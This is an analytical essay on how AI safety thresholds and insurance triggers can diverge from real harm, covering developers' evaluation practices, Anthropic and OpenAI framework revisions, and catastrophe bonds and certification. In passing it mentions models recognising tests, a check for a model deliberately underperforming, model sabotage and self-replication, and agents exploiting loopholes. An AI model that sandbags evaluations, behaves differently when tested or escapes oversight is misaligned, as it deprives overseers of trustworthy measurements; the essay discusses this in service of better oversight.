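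Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving Volkswagen's cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, and the affair cost it more than €30 billion. The risk of such losses did not deter the company, presumably because the people involved did not expect anyone to check.

No case comparable to Volkswagen's emissions fraud has come to light at an AI developer. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, but this can arise in training without anyone intending it. The Volkswagen case is still a useful warning because the regulators' instruments worked and the cars passed. Exposing the fraud required measuring the harm itself in ordinary driving. Outsiders could do that with a car they had bought or rented, but they cannot do it with an unreleased model.

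### Six ways to move an AI trigger

The evidence that developers lower scores or avoid thresholds without reducing harm varies greatly between methods.

| Method | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Testing a model with weak prompts or tools | It has happened, with no evidence of intent |
| Choosing among tests, results or dates | Companies did it on a public ranking, but no case involves a safety trigger |
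| Training on items like those in the test | It raises scores on a public ranking; for safety triggers, only the opportunity is clear |
| Staying just under a compute limit | Only the opportunity is clear |
| Keeping a model internal | It happens, for several reasons |
| Redefining the threshold | It has happened repeatedly, with published reasons |

### Weak tests

A capability evaluation measures only what testers manage to elicit from a model. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It blamed part of the wider problem on testing every three months, which it said had pushed teams to run evaluations often instead of improving them. It doubled the interval to six months. It also dropped a rule that fixed how much computing power to use for elicitation, and another that required a sixfold safety margin below each threshold, on the grounds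 that the science could not yet support a precise margin.

Anthropic itself disclosed all of this, and also that one round of tests ran three days late. These disclosures count against a deliberate attempt to hide anything. But intent is hard to establish either way, because a tester who stops early leaves no evidence and saves money.

Rushed testing, like a weak test method, tends to lower a model's danger score, whatever the reason for the rush, because testers have less time to find what the model can do. The Decoder mentions reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

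Outside testers depend on the developer to tell them whether a result is misleading. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of assurances about the test conditions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that these answers increased METR's confidence in the results, though they relied on OpenAI's word. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and judged this unlikely.

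### Choosing results and training for the test

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and say which they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that a small group of companies could test many versions of a model privately and submit only the best. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period covered, and Meta tried 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the top score. The researchers also entered several versions on the real site and confirmed that choosing the best one could raise a developer's ranking even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

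A developer could use the same trick on a danger score by keeping the lowest result instead of the highest. Suppose the threshold is 50, a model's true score is 52, and results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single run falls below the threshold about 25% of the time, but at least one of ten runs of the same model does so about 95% of the time.

The Arena case is good evidence that large developers select favorable results when the rules allow it. It is weaker evidence that they would do the same with safety tests, because picking the best version of a chatbot is close to ordinary product development, while discarding nine dangerous results would be hard to defend to a regulator or to the company's own staff.

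Training for the test can raise scores much more. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that adding Arena data to a model's training improved its results on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the format and topics popular on a ranking. A developer could similarly train a model to refuse a safety benchmark's questions and others worded like them.

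Training on known failures isn't always gaming. OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's misbehaviour, and improving the results also made the model safer in use. In Baker's model, that work moved both the metric and real safety, whereas training that helps only with familiar wording moves just the metric. The score looks the same in both cases, so only tests in new situations can show whether real safety has improved.

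### Compute limits and internal models

A developer that plans a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5% and stay below the Californian threshold. The model would be slightly worse at most, and the developer would avoid the duties that come with a frontier model. It could also shift computation from training to running the model, which the law doesn't count. There is little public evidence that any developer has done either. DeepSeek's V3 was at about a third of the European threshold, too far below to suggest that the threshold determined its size. Bunching just under a threshold would suggest that developers were avoiding it, but outsiders can look for this only if developers publish their compute totals.

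Developers commonly keep models internal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, and that METR recorded the date each model became available to most employees. Outside observers who track only public launches miss the period of internal use, when a model may already be helping to build its successor.

Anthropic's risk reports, introduced in February 2026, partly close the gap. They cover every public model, but Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they cover an internal model only when Anthropic decides it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Since July, each report can describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model that staff start using after that date may not appear until the next scheduled report, unless Anthropic issues an update sooner.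 Anthropic says it made the change because thorough reports take time to write.

A company may also hold a model back because it is dangerous. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security work could keep up. The company gives up revenue by doing this, so it would be unreasonable to call the pause evasion. But a pause in release does not by itself stop employees from using a model, and internal use was enough to cause the breach at Hugging Face.

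### Rewriting the threshold

Company frameworks give developers the most direct way to avoid a response, because developers can change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023 and publishes a log of the changes, so its record is unusually easy to study. Four of the changes made a trigger less likely to fire or reduced the response it requires.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
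|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and survive without human help now prompted more testing instead of stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability did not call for those safeguards |
| May 2025 | The next security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger was many users with unguarded access |
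| February 2026 | One threshold for AI research replaced two, and the implied promise to pause disappeared | A company that paused alone could fall behind less careful rivals |
| July 2026 | The threshold for AI research required overall progress to speed up, however much AI contributed to it | The threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement |

Other revisions strengthened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes in March 2025, and later a category for sabotage by its own models. It also gave outside reviewers a larger role. The log therefore doesn't show a steady weakening, though the timing of two changes deserves attention.

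The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the security standard. The February 2026 change came two weeks after Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the lower research threshold. A model would cross that threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic would then have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The replacement was close to the old upper threshold, a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Williams and Freund note that the company no longer commits to making such a case, though it recommends one for the whole industry.

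A company might move a safety trigger to escape an inconvenient constraint, or because it discovered, as the threshold came near, that it had drawn the line badly. Some facts favour the second explanation in Anthropic's case. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report even though it had judged its model to be below the threshold, and it did not lower any safeguards already in place. Anthropic also says it could have defined the later safety levels so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It dropped its unilateral promise instead, which was more honest but left the public with less protection if Anthropic's rivals did nothing.

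The July change in definition can determine whether the threshold is met. The policy counts progress as having doubled when one year brings what would otherwise take two. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If AI tools would have produced that 81-fold improvement but a chip shortage held it to ninefold, the threshold is not met under the revised wording. Anthropic argues that if progress isn't speeding up, there may be little reason to expect a runaway acceleration, which is a fair reading of a threshold about self-improvement. But AI would be doing much of the research in such a year, and someone worried about whether people still understood the work would want the trigger to fire.

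### An estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

A month after that change, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI was clearly speeding up its research, but put the speed-up at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

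METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

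The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. In METR's separate October study of Anthropic, the main estimate from benchmarks was that capabilities were improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. An honest assessor could therefore have placed the company above or below the threshold. Anthropic's public wording was accurate about the central estimate but didn't mention how close it was to the threshold.

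On November 10 Anthropic reversed its position and said that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, cites an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects.

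This was the opposite of avoiding a trigger, and Baker's model suggests why it may have become easier. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold reached, because that would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Under the current policy, the company's own plans at the research threshold are goals, such as logging all critical development work and pursuing ambitious security research. Its recommendations for the whole industry are far stricter, but it does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. The February revision reduced b, the value to Anthropic of staying below the line. A weaker incentive distorts the measurement less, but reaching the threshold also leads to a lighter response.

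One declaration cannot prove this explanation. Anthropic's research may have sped up between August and November, and because the company was about to sell shares, it had reason to be careful about what it told investors.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that frontier developers will change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in an apparently harmless way. He also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous in the way the rules were meant to capture, even if it is technically below the threshold. If he is right, the developer's judgement matters more than the written trigger in both cases. He would still prefer companies to honour a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, because a commitment that binds only when the company agrees with it adds little.

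### When a rival's conduct moves the threshold

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to change its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to acknowledge the change publicly and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

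The argument for the clause is that one company's safeguards prevent little harm if attackers can use an equally capable model elsewhere. But the clause makes OpenAI's response depend partly on something unrelated to the danger of its own model. Requiring safeguards to be more protective than a rival's also sets a low minimum if the rival has almost none. If a rival's safeguards stop 10% of attacks, a company could weaken its own from stopping 90% to stopping 20% and still meet this condition. The real limit therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself assesses.

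Anthropic's earlier policies had a similar escape clause in a footnote. The first version limited it to an extreme emergency, and the second extended it to cases where a rival was on track to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. The current policy instead sets out when Anthropic will do more. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development or deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same case, it will match or exceed their protection. If one competitor finds a much better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay a release.

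These conditions strengthen safeguards, whereas OpenAI's clause allows them to be weakened, but they start from a lower base than Anthropic's old promises. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information to judge. A company that prefers not to delay can reasonably say that it doesn't know what its rivals are doing.

### Reasons to report a bad result

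Reputation works against all of these temptations. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes hard for a small number of researchers. As with any other incentive, though, recruits and customers reward the practices they can see, so a developer gains more from a safeguard that is easy to advertise than from an equally useful one that isn't.

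Legal liability gives developers a reason to avoid false statements. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and securities law lets investors sue over a misleading prospectus. Anthropic's filings suggest that this pressure has some effect. In the first version, in October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. The declaration about the research threshold followed in the third version, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it on Anthropic's news or policy pages. But liability can also discourage testing, because a company that hasn't run a test has no bad result to disclose.

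Developers also publish system cards, which are long reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. These give critics something to check, but much of the evidence still comes from the developer. For the Mythos 5.1 card, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

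Outside criticism does reach the public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic could veto publication of a later review, of the section on misaligned models, or remove any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. In November, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so because the details could help other developers go faster. That is a real danger,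 but readers can't tell how far it justifies each removal.

Developers have also reported failures that nobody else had noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters and raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Anthropic strengthened the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra in August 2026, each before it was sure that a threshold had been crossed. A simple model of a developer that cares only about its score would not predict these decisions, because both cost money and slowed the companies down.

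## What the mismatch does to deployers, insurers and people harmed

When a harm doesn't set off a trigger, someone still bears the loss. Developers choose most AI triggers. Deployers, the companies that use AI systems in their business, can buy insurance that pays out when a trigger they have agreed to is met, but patients, customers or bystanders who get hurt usually haven't agreed to any trigger.

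### Who pays under each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who bears a missed harm | Who bears a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Index cover for a deployer's own losses | The deployer | The insurer |
| Liability insurance, which pays what a deployer legally owes to others | The people harmed, if they cannot prove that the deployer is liable | The insurer |
| Catastrophe bond that a developer issues | The developer if it is liable, and the people harmed if it is not or cannot pay | The bond's investors |
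| Test score that sets off a developer's safeguards | The people harmed, unless a court awards them damages | The developer and its users |

Liability insurance has no numerical trigger, but it depends on legal liability, which is an imperfect measure of harm. An injured person may be unable to show which company's system caused the injury, or that anyone was careless.

Insurers can also end up covering harms they never priced. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that didn't mention AI. Some insurers are now excluding that risk. Leung and colleagues describe standard exclusions for generative AI that American insurers could adopt from January 2026, and a much broader one from the insurer W. R. Berkley. Once a policy excludes AI, the deployer bears the loss, or the people harmed do if the deployer can't pay.

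Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay what it may owe. If a company with $50 million causes $500 million of damage, other people bear at least $450 million of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists being judgment-proof among the reasons companies take too little care, since they have no financial reason to prevent damage they could not pay for.

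### Cloud-outage cover and the incentive to keep a backup

Insurance against outages at cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage, works much like rainfall insurance. The broker Howden's *Cloud Outage Insurance* describes a policy in which the buyer chooses a payout per hour, a waiting period and a maximum duration. A separate company, Parametrix, monitors the cloud services and detects outages. After an Azure outage of 2 hours and 24 minutes met the policy's trigger, Parametrix promised payment within weeks of customers confirming their losses, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cloud insurer Parametrix says claims 'triggered' after MS Azure outage*. The insurer AIG began selling similar cover in August 2026, according to Willard (2026), *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*.

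The waiting period can decide whether a policy pays. The American Academy of Actuaries contrasts Parametrix's one-hour wait with the 12 hours or more common in cyber insurance. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, the disruption lasted up to 12 hours and affected more than 70,000 organisations, according to Actuarial Review. A 12-hour wait would have ruled out payment for nearly all of them. Hours of downtime are still a rough measure of loss. FF News reports that the outage's two phases affected companies differently depending on how they had built their systems.

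Such a policy can preserve a company's incentive to prevent losses. Suppose an outage would cost an online shop $100,000, and a backup with a second cloud provider would cost $40,000 and prevent the whole loss. The table shows the shop's result in a year with one outage, before the insurance premium.

| Cover | Without backup | With backup | Gain from having the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$100,000 | −$40,000 | $60,000 |
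| Indemnity for the full loss | $0 | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| Fixed $80,000 for any outage | −$20,000 | +$40,000 | $60,000 |
| Fixed $80,000, only if the shop loses money | −$20,000 | −$40,000 | −$20,000 |

With a fixed payment for any outage, the shop receives $80,000 whether or not it has a backup, so it keeps every dollar the backup saves. Under full indemnity cover, the insurer gets that saving, and the shop has no reason to pay for the backup.

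Actual outage policies are closer to the last row. According to Howden, customers must sign a declaration that they suffered damage, and those who keep operating through a backup region receive nothing. This rule stops companies from profiting from a false alarm, but it penalises those that arranged a backup. A lower premium can correct this. Howden lists backup between regions among the pricing factors, and in the example a discount of more than $20,000 would make the backup worthwhile again.

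The cover excludes planned maintenance, government action, war and degraded service. The exclusion for degraded service would matter most for AI, because a model can stay online while its answers get worse. Parametrix has extended its monitoring to AI services such as ChatGPT and suggests that insurers could use the data to design cover for AI outages. Such a policy would not pay for wrong answers from a model that was still online.

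### Cover for AI that underperforms

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 under the name aiSure. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the main version, in which a company that sells an AI model guarantees the model's performance to customers. Munich Re backs the guarantee and covers the customers' losses if the model falls short. Other versions cover discrimination lawsuits, copyright claims, and a company's losses from AI that it uses itself.

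Mosaic, a Bermudian insurer, now offers up to €15 million of this cover. The insurer and the seller agree a performance threshold for each model, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A model that values property might have to come within 10% of the final sale price, a quality-control system might have to detect 95% of defects, and a fraud detector might have to catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. The insurer compares the model's predictions with what happened. It wants a history of such comparisons before it sells a policy, and no such history exists for tests of dangerous capabilities.

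aiSure combines an index with indemnity, because a measured failure fires the trigger and the payment then follows the loss. A false alarm therefore costs the insurer little, but a harm can still go unpaid. Suppose a fraud detector with a 98% guarantee faces 10,000 frauds and misses 150, one of them worth $5 million. It has caught 98.5%, so the guarantee pays nothing. Another detector misses 250 frauds of $100 each. It has caught only 97.5%, so the guarantee pays, although the loss is just $25,000. Measuring the value of the frauds instead of their number would remove this particular mismatch.

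Munich Re's *aiSelf*, which covers companies that use their own models, has a less precise trigger. In its example, a bank replaces its property valuers with AI, and Munich Re pays when the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Someone has to judge what a human valuer would have done, which is closer to adjusting a claim than to reading a measurement.

Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* reports that outages, data breaches and negligent deployment are left to a company's other policies. A detection guarantee can also leave out the people the model is used on. A fraud detector can reach 98% detection by flagging more transactions, including honest customers' payments. The bank gets the performance it paid for, but the customers whose payments it blocks have no claim under the guarantee.

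### When other people bear the loss

A fixed payout preserves whatever incentive the policyholder already had, even if that incentive was too weak. Suppose the online shop's AI agent might leak customers' card details, costing the customers $100,000. The shop has a 30% chance of having to compensate them in full, so it expects to pay $30,000. A $40,000 precaution that prevented the leak would be well worth it to the customers, but it would cost the shop $10,000 more than it expects to pay in compensation. Adding a fixed $80,000 payout for a leak doesn't change the shop's incentive if it receives the same sum whether or not it takes the precaution.

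The result is worse if the payout depends on the leak, because the shop would receive $80,000 and expect to owe $30,000, leaving it $50,000 better off. The shop can make a leak more likely by neglecting its agent, whereas it cannot cause an outage in Amazon's cloud. If it also supplies the measurements, it can influence the index directly, as developers can with their own test scores.

Paying only for actual losses, as aiSure does, keeps policyholders from profiting when a model fails. It also brings back ordinary moral hazard, which insurers have to limit with deductibles, inspections and prices that depend on the model's quality.

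The money may not reach the people harmed, either. Parametrix advertises that its policies place "no restriction on the use of claims funds". This suits a shop that needs cash after an outage. But if such a policy covered harm to other people, the victims would depend on the policyholder's goodwill or a lawsuit for compensation.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI developers

Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for harms too large for ordinary insurers. A developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a specified AI disaster occurred, some or all of the money would go towards the damage. Otherwise the investors would get it back. They describe three kinds of trigger:

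| Trigger | What fires it | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court decision | An award of damages | Accurate | Victims and investors may wait years |
| Measured event | For example, an AI gains access to more than a set amount of resources on its own | Fast | The event may not indicate a catastrophe |
| Industry losses | Losses attributed to AI pass a set total across all developers | No dispute about which company was responsible | Each developer has less reason to be careful |

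The industry trigger weakens each developer's incentive to prevent a payout. If five developers share a $500 million payout equally, one that prevents it saves itself only $100 million. Someone must also still decide which losses AI caused. Reti and Weil expect early bonds to combine triggers, for instance by holding money in escrow until a court confirms liability.

The bonds are also meant to make disasters less likely. An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would rate each developer's safety practices, much as credit ratings grade borrowers, and a developer with a poor rating would pay a higher coupon. The rating that sets the coupon may not track danger, which could create a second mismatch.

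Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. They then add four to six times that amount to compensate for the uncertainty:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support between $357 million (50/0.14) and $500 million (50/0.10) of collateral, which Reti and Weil round to $350–500 million. At the assumed 2% probability, expected payouts would be only $7 million to $10 million a year, though they acknowledge that the true probability is highly uncertain.

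Clarke's rule for farmers gives a rough idea of how reliable the trigger would have to be. Cover is worth buying only if the chance of a payout after a loss exceeds the price per dollar of cover, here 10 to 14 cents. A trigger that missed 80% of catastrophes would meet that standard, because it would pay out after the other 20%. A very cheap bond could meet it with an even less reliable trigger. But the rule is only about whether cover is worthwhile for the buyer. When the trigger missed a catastrophe, the people harmed would have to rely on the developer's own assets.

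Even if the trigger worked, the collateral Reti and Weil propose would run out quickly. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of property damage, at least twice that collateral. Reti and Weil call their figure a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. In American nuclear insurance, by comparison, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government stands behind both, according to Trout and colleagues.

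The safety incentive would also start small. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if a better rating lowered its coupon from 14% to 10%. According to Reti and Weil, leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so $4 million is unlikely to change their plans. A developer with $1 billion of cover would save $40 million a year, and a public rating might also affect its reputation.

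### Risk bonds whose issuers choose the trigger

A separate proposal, for AI risk bonds, concerns failures of current systems, such as an agent that exploits a loophole in its instructions or a model that keeps stating falsehoods where accuracy matters. It lets the developer that issues the bond choose the trigger, on the grounds that nobody can list every possible failure in advance and a regulator's fixed list would soon be out of date. Independent auditors would rate the developer's risk management and its trigger. Investors would then demand a higher return on a bond with a weak or vague trigger, or refuse to buy it.

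To limit conflicts of interest, a neutral body could assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, and auditors would be barred from selling advice to the companies they rate. They would certify that a developer manages its risks well, without claiming to predict what its system will do.

The proposal comes with a mathematical model. Let Z be the system's effect on the world, with negative values for harm, and let τ be the trigger. Investors lose everything if Z falls to τ or below. With the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that the model uses for convenience, the probability of this is

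F = 1/(1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

where μ is the average effect that investors expect and s measures how widely they think the effect could vary. Investors can also put their money in a safe asset that returns r for each dollar. In the simplest case, where they don't mind risk, the bond must return R for each dollar when the trigger stays silent, so that

(1 − F) × R = r

A safer system has a higher μ, and a more predictable one has a lower s. Both changes reduce F, so the developer pays less, as the bond's proponents want. But F also falls when the developer makes the trigger harder to reach. The numbers below are invented and assume a safe return of 4%.

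| Bond | μ | s | τ | Chance of payout | Return investors require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Safer system | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| More predictable system | 0 | 0.8 | −4 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Trigger that is harder to reach | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0.7% | 4.7% |

Investors reward the last change exactly as much as the first two, although it prevents no harm and leaves everyone hurt by an effect between −4 and −5 without compensation. Investors in the proponents' model dislike risk, so they would require higher returns, but they would still treat the three changes alike because only F affects them.

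Investors have reason to punish a vague trigger, which could lead to an unexpected payout or a lawsuit, but a clear trigger that almost never fires makes the bond safer for them. This seriously weakens the idea that investors will punish weak triggers. Even if an auditor rated such a trigger poorly, investors who understood the contract would still want to buy the bond. The system's potential victims would lose from a weak trigger, but they aren't buying the bond, so somebody would have to set a minimum standard for triggers on their behalf.

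### Why bonds still need standards and audits

Neither proposal supplies a tested trigger. Reti and Weil leave the choice of trigger to market experiments and say that real incidents would be the most convincing demonstration that one works, while the AI risk bonds proposal leaves it to each issuer. Leung and colleagues compared six ways to cover the failure of a widely used model and expect catastrophe bonds to be the fifth to arrive, before only a government backstop. They think these bonds will become plausible once there is enough incident data to define a trigger. Some AI providers already promise by contract to cover some of their customers' legal claims, and arrangements to switch between providers also exist.

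Trout and colleagues add that a bond cannot replace standards, underwriting (assessing and pricing a risk) or audits. Developers know far more about their systems than investors do, so pricing the bond first requires a costly assessment. Companies have already issued such bonds in cyber insurance, but the bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover. This is partly because investors must put up the full amount in advance, which makes the cover expensive.

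Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains the AIUC-1 certification standard, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. It is still persuasive, and both bond proposals largely accept it. The Catastrophic Risk Index would rely on outside evaluations and audits, and AI risk bonds would need accredited auditors and agreed tests. Bonds could bring in more money to pay for damage, and investors might press developers to disclose more. But the bonds' price would reflect the chance that the trigger fires, so it would be a good guide to danger only if the trigger closely tracks the harm.

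### Certificates and false reassurance

A deployer may treat a certificate, or a trigger that hasn't fired, as proof that a system is safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, two of the ten harmful ones passed the test. A deployer that stopped monitoring after a pass would have no way to notice that it was using one of those two.

Certificates also rest on very different evidence. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards and frameworks deal with hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The international standard ISO 42001 requires organisations to define and document how they check their systems, but doesn't mention hallucinations. The risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends safeguards against them, but is voluntary and offers no certificate. AIUC-1, to which Trout and colleagues disclose a connection, requires specific safeguards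 and passing scores on tests that outside evaluators repeat every quarter. A buyer who knows only that a vendor has a certificate can't tell whether anyone tested the product.

American law gives deployers little reason to stop at a certificate. Trout and colleagues explain that under US common law, certification will almost never decide a negligence case on its own. Courts ask whether a further precaution was worth its cost, a test known as the Hand formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

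B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose having staff check an AI system's advice would cost a hospital $10,000 and cut the chance of a $2 million injury from 2% to 1%. The check would prevent $20,000 of expected harm, so the hospital should pay for it whether or not the system has a certificate.

The paperwork behind a certificate may be more useful in court than the certificate itself, since it can show which risks a company considered and what it did about them. But in cyber insurance, a lapsed or misrepresented certificate can lead to a dispute over whether the insurer must pay, and AI insurers could include similar conditions in their policies. A deployer that let its certificate lapse might then have no proof of care or insurance after an accident.

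Some legislative proposals would give certified companies a defence against lawsuits. Others would let government-licensed private bodies test products, and a company whose product passed would be presumed to have taken due care. Companies would have a stronger reason to seek certification, but people harmed by a certified product would find it harder to recover their losses. Trout and colleagues warn that lawmakers might lock in a standard that is unrelated to risk or easy to game. A deployer that met such a standard would have met its legal duty, and victims would bear the harm that the standard missed.

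### When insurers reduce harm

Insurers can push customers to be more careful by inspecting their businesses, charging them according to their risk or refusing to cover them. They can also pay for safety research. When the added care outweighs moral hazard, Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect. One study he cites found that American drivers who let insurers monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer when monitored.

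Liability insurers save money when claims fall, even if harm does not. Trout cites research that found insurers coached employers mainly on how to avoid being sued, and that lawyers hired through cyber insurance helped companies hide damaging information. He argues that clear and strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, makes these tactics less useful and safety work more attractive.

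Insurers make more effort when a few large policies expose them to very large losses. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers do worse when harm appears decades later, criminals cause it, or the technology and the law keep changing. Frontier AI has a few large developers, which favours close supervision, but the technology changes quickly, liability rules are unsettled, and criminal misuse is one of the main dangers.

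Nuclear power shows what insurers can do and where they can fall short. American operators already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Afterwards the industry set up an inspection body and a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual insures only operators that belong to the inspection body, and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout thinks mutuals are especially good at this kind of supervision because an accident at one plant damages every member.

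He recommends that governments require the main AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer, and bar them from using an insurer owned by a single developer. He expects that, without a requirement, the most overconfident companies would buy the least cover. The case for a mutual is plausible, but it rests mainly on examples from other industries, and the nuclear industry created its mutual only after an accident.

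How an insurer pays also affects its reasons to supervise customers. An insurer that pays actual losses saves money whenever a customer prevents harm, while one that pays on an index saves money only when the trigger fires less often, because it pays nothing for harms the trigger misses. If a bond paid out only when an AI system gained control of a set amount of resources, its investors would have a financial reason to press for limits on what the system could access, but not to ask about a model that helped someone make a weapon without crossing that threshold.

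## Setting thresholds and adding second checks

Someone has to choose the threshold in every bond, law and company framework, and moving it to miss fewer harms causes more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how burdensome the response is and how much harm it prevents.

### When a response is worth its cost

Let P be the probability that a model with a given test score will cause a serious harm if its developer does nothing. Let L be the size of that harm, e the share of it that the response would prevent, and C the cost of the response, which the developer pays whether or not the harm was coming. Responding is cheaper on average when

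C + P(1 − e)L < PL

which simplifies to

P > C/(eL)

If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent half of a $10 billion harm, the loss they would prevent (eL) is $5 billion. The developer should respond once the probability of the harm exceeds $50 million/$5 billion, or 1%. The Hand formula in negligence law makes the same comparison.

Of every 100 models exactly at that threshold, 99 would have been harmless, so a threshold isn't necessarily badly set just because a large share of its alarms are false.

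A developer knows only one of the rule's four numbers, C, at all well. P is the hardest to estimate because it depends on both the test and how common the harm is. The invented test from earlier, which flags 80% of harmful releases and 10% of harmless ones, multiplies the odds of harm by eight. If 1 release in 500 would cause harm, a flag raises the probability to 1.6%, which justifies spending the $50 million, but if the figure is 1 in 1,000, a flag raises it only to 0.8%, which doesn't. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a catastrophic harm, or whether both are far off.

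The rule gives some guidance even when P is uncertain. Expected harm rises in proportion to P, so only the average estimate matters. If a developer trusts two experts equally, and one puts the probability at 0.1% and the other at 10%, the average is about 5%, and the developer should respond. This method's weakness is that the most alarmed expert nearly always decides the result.

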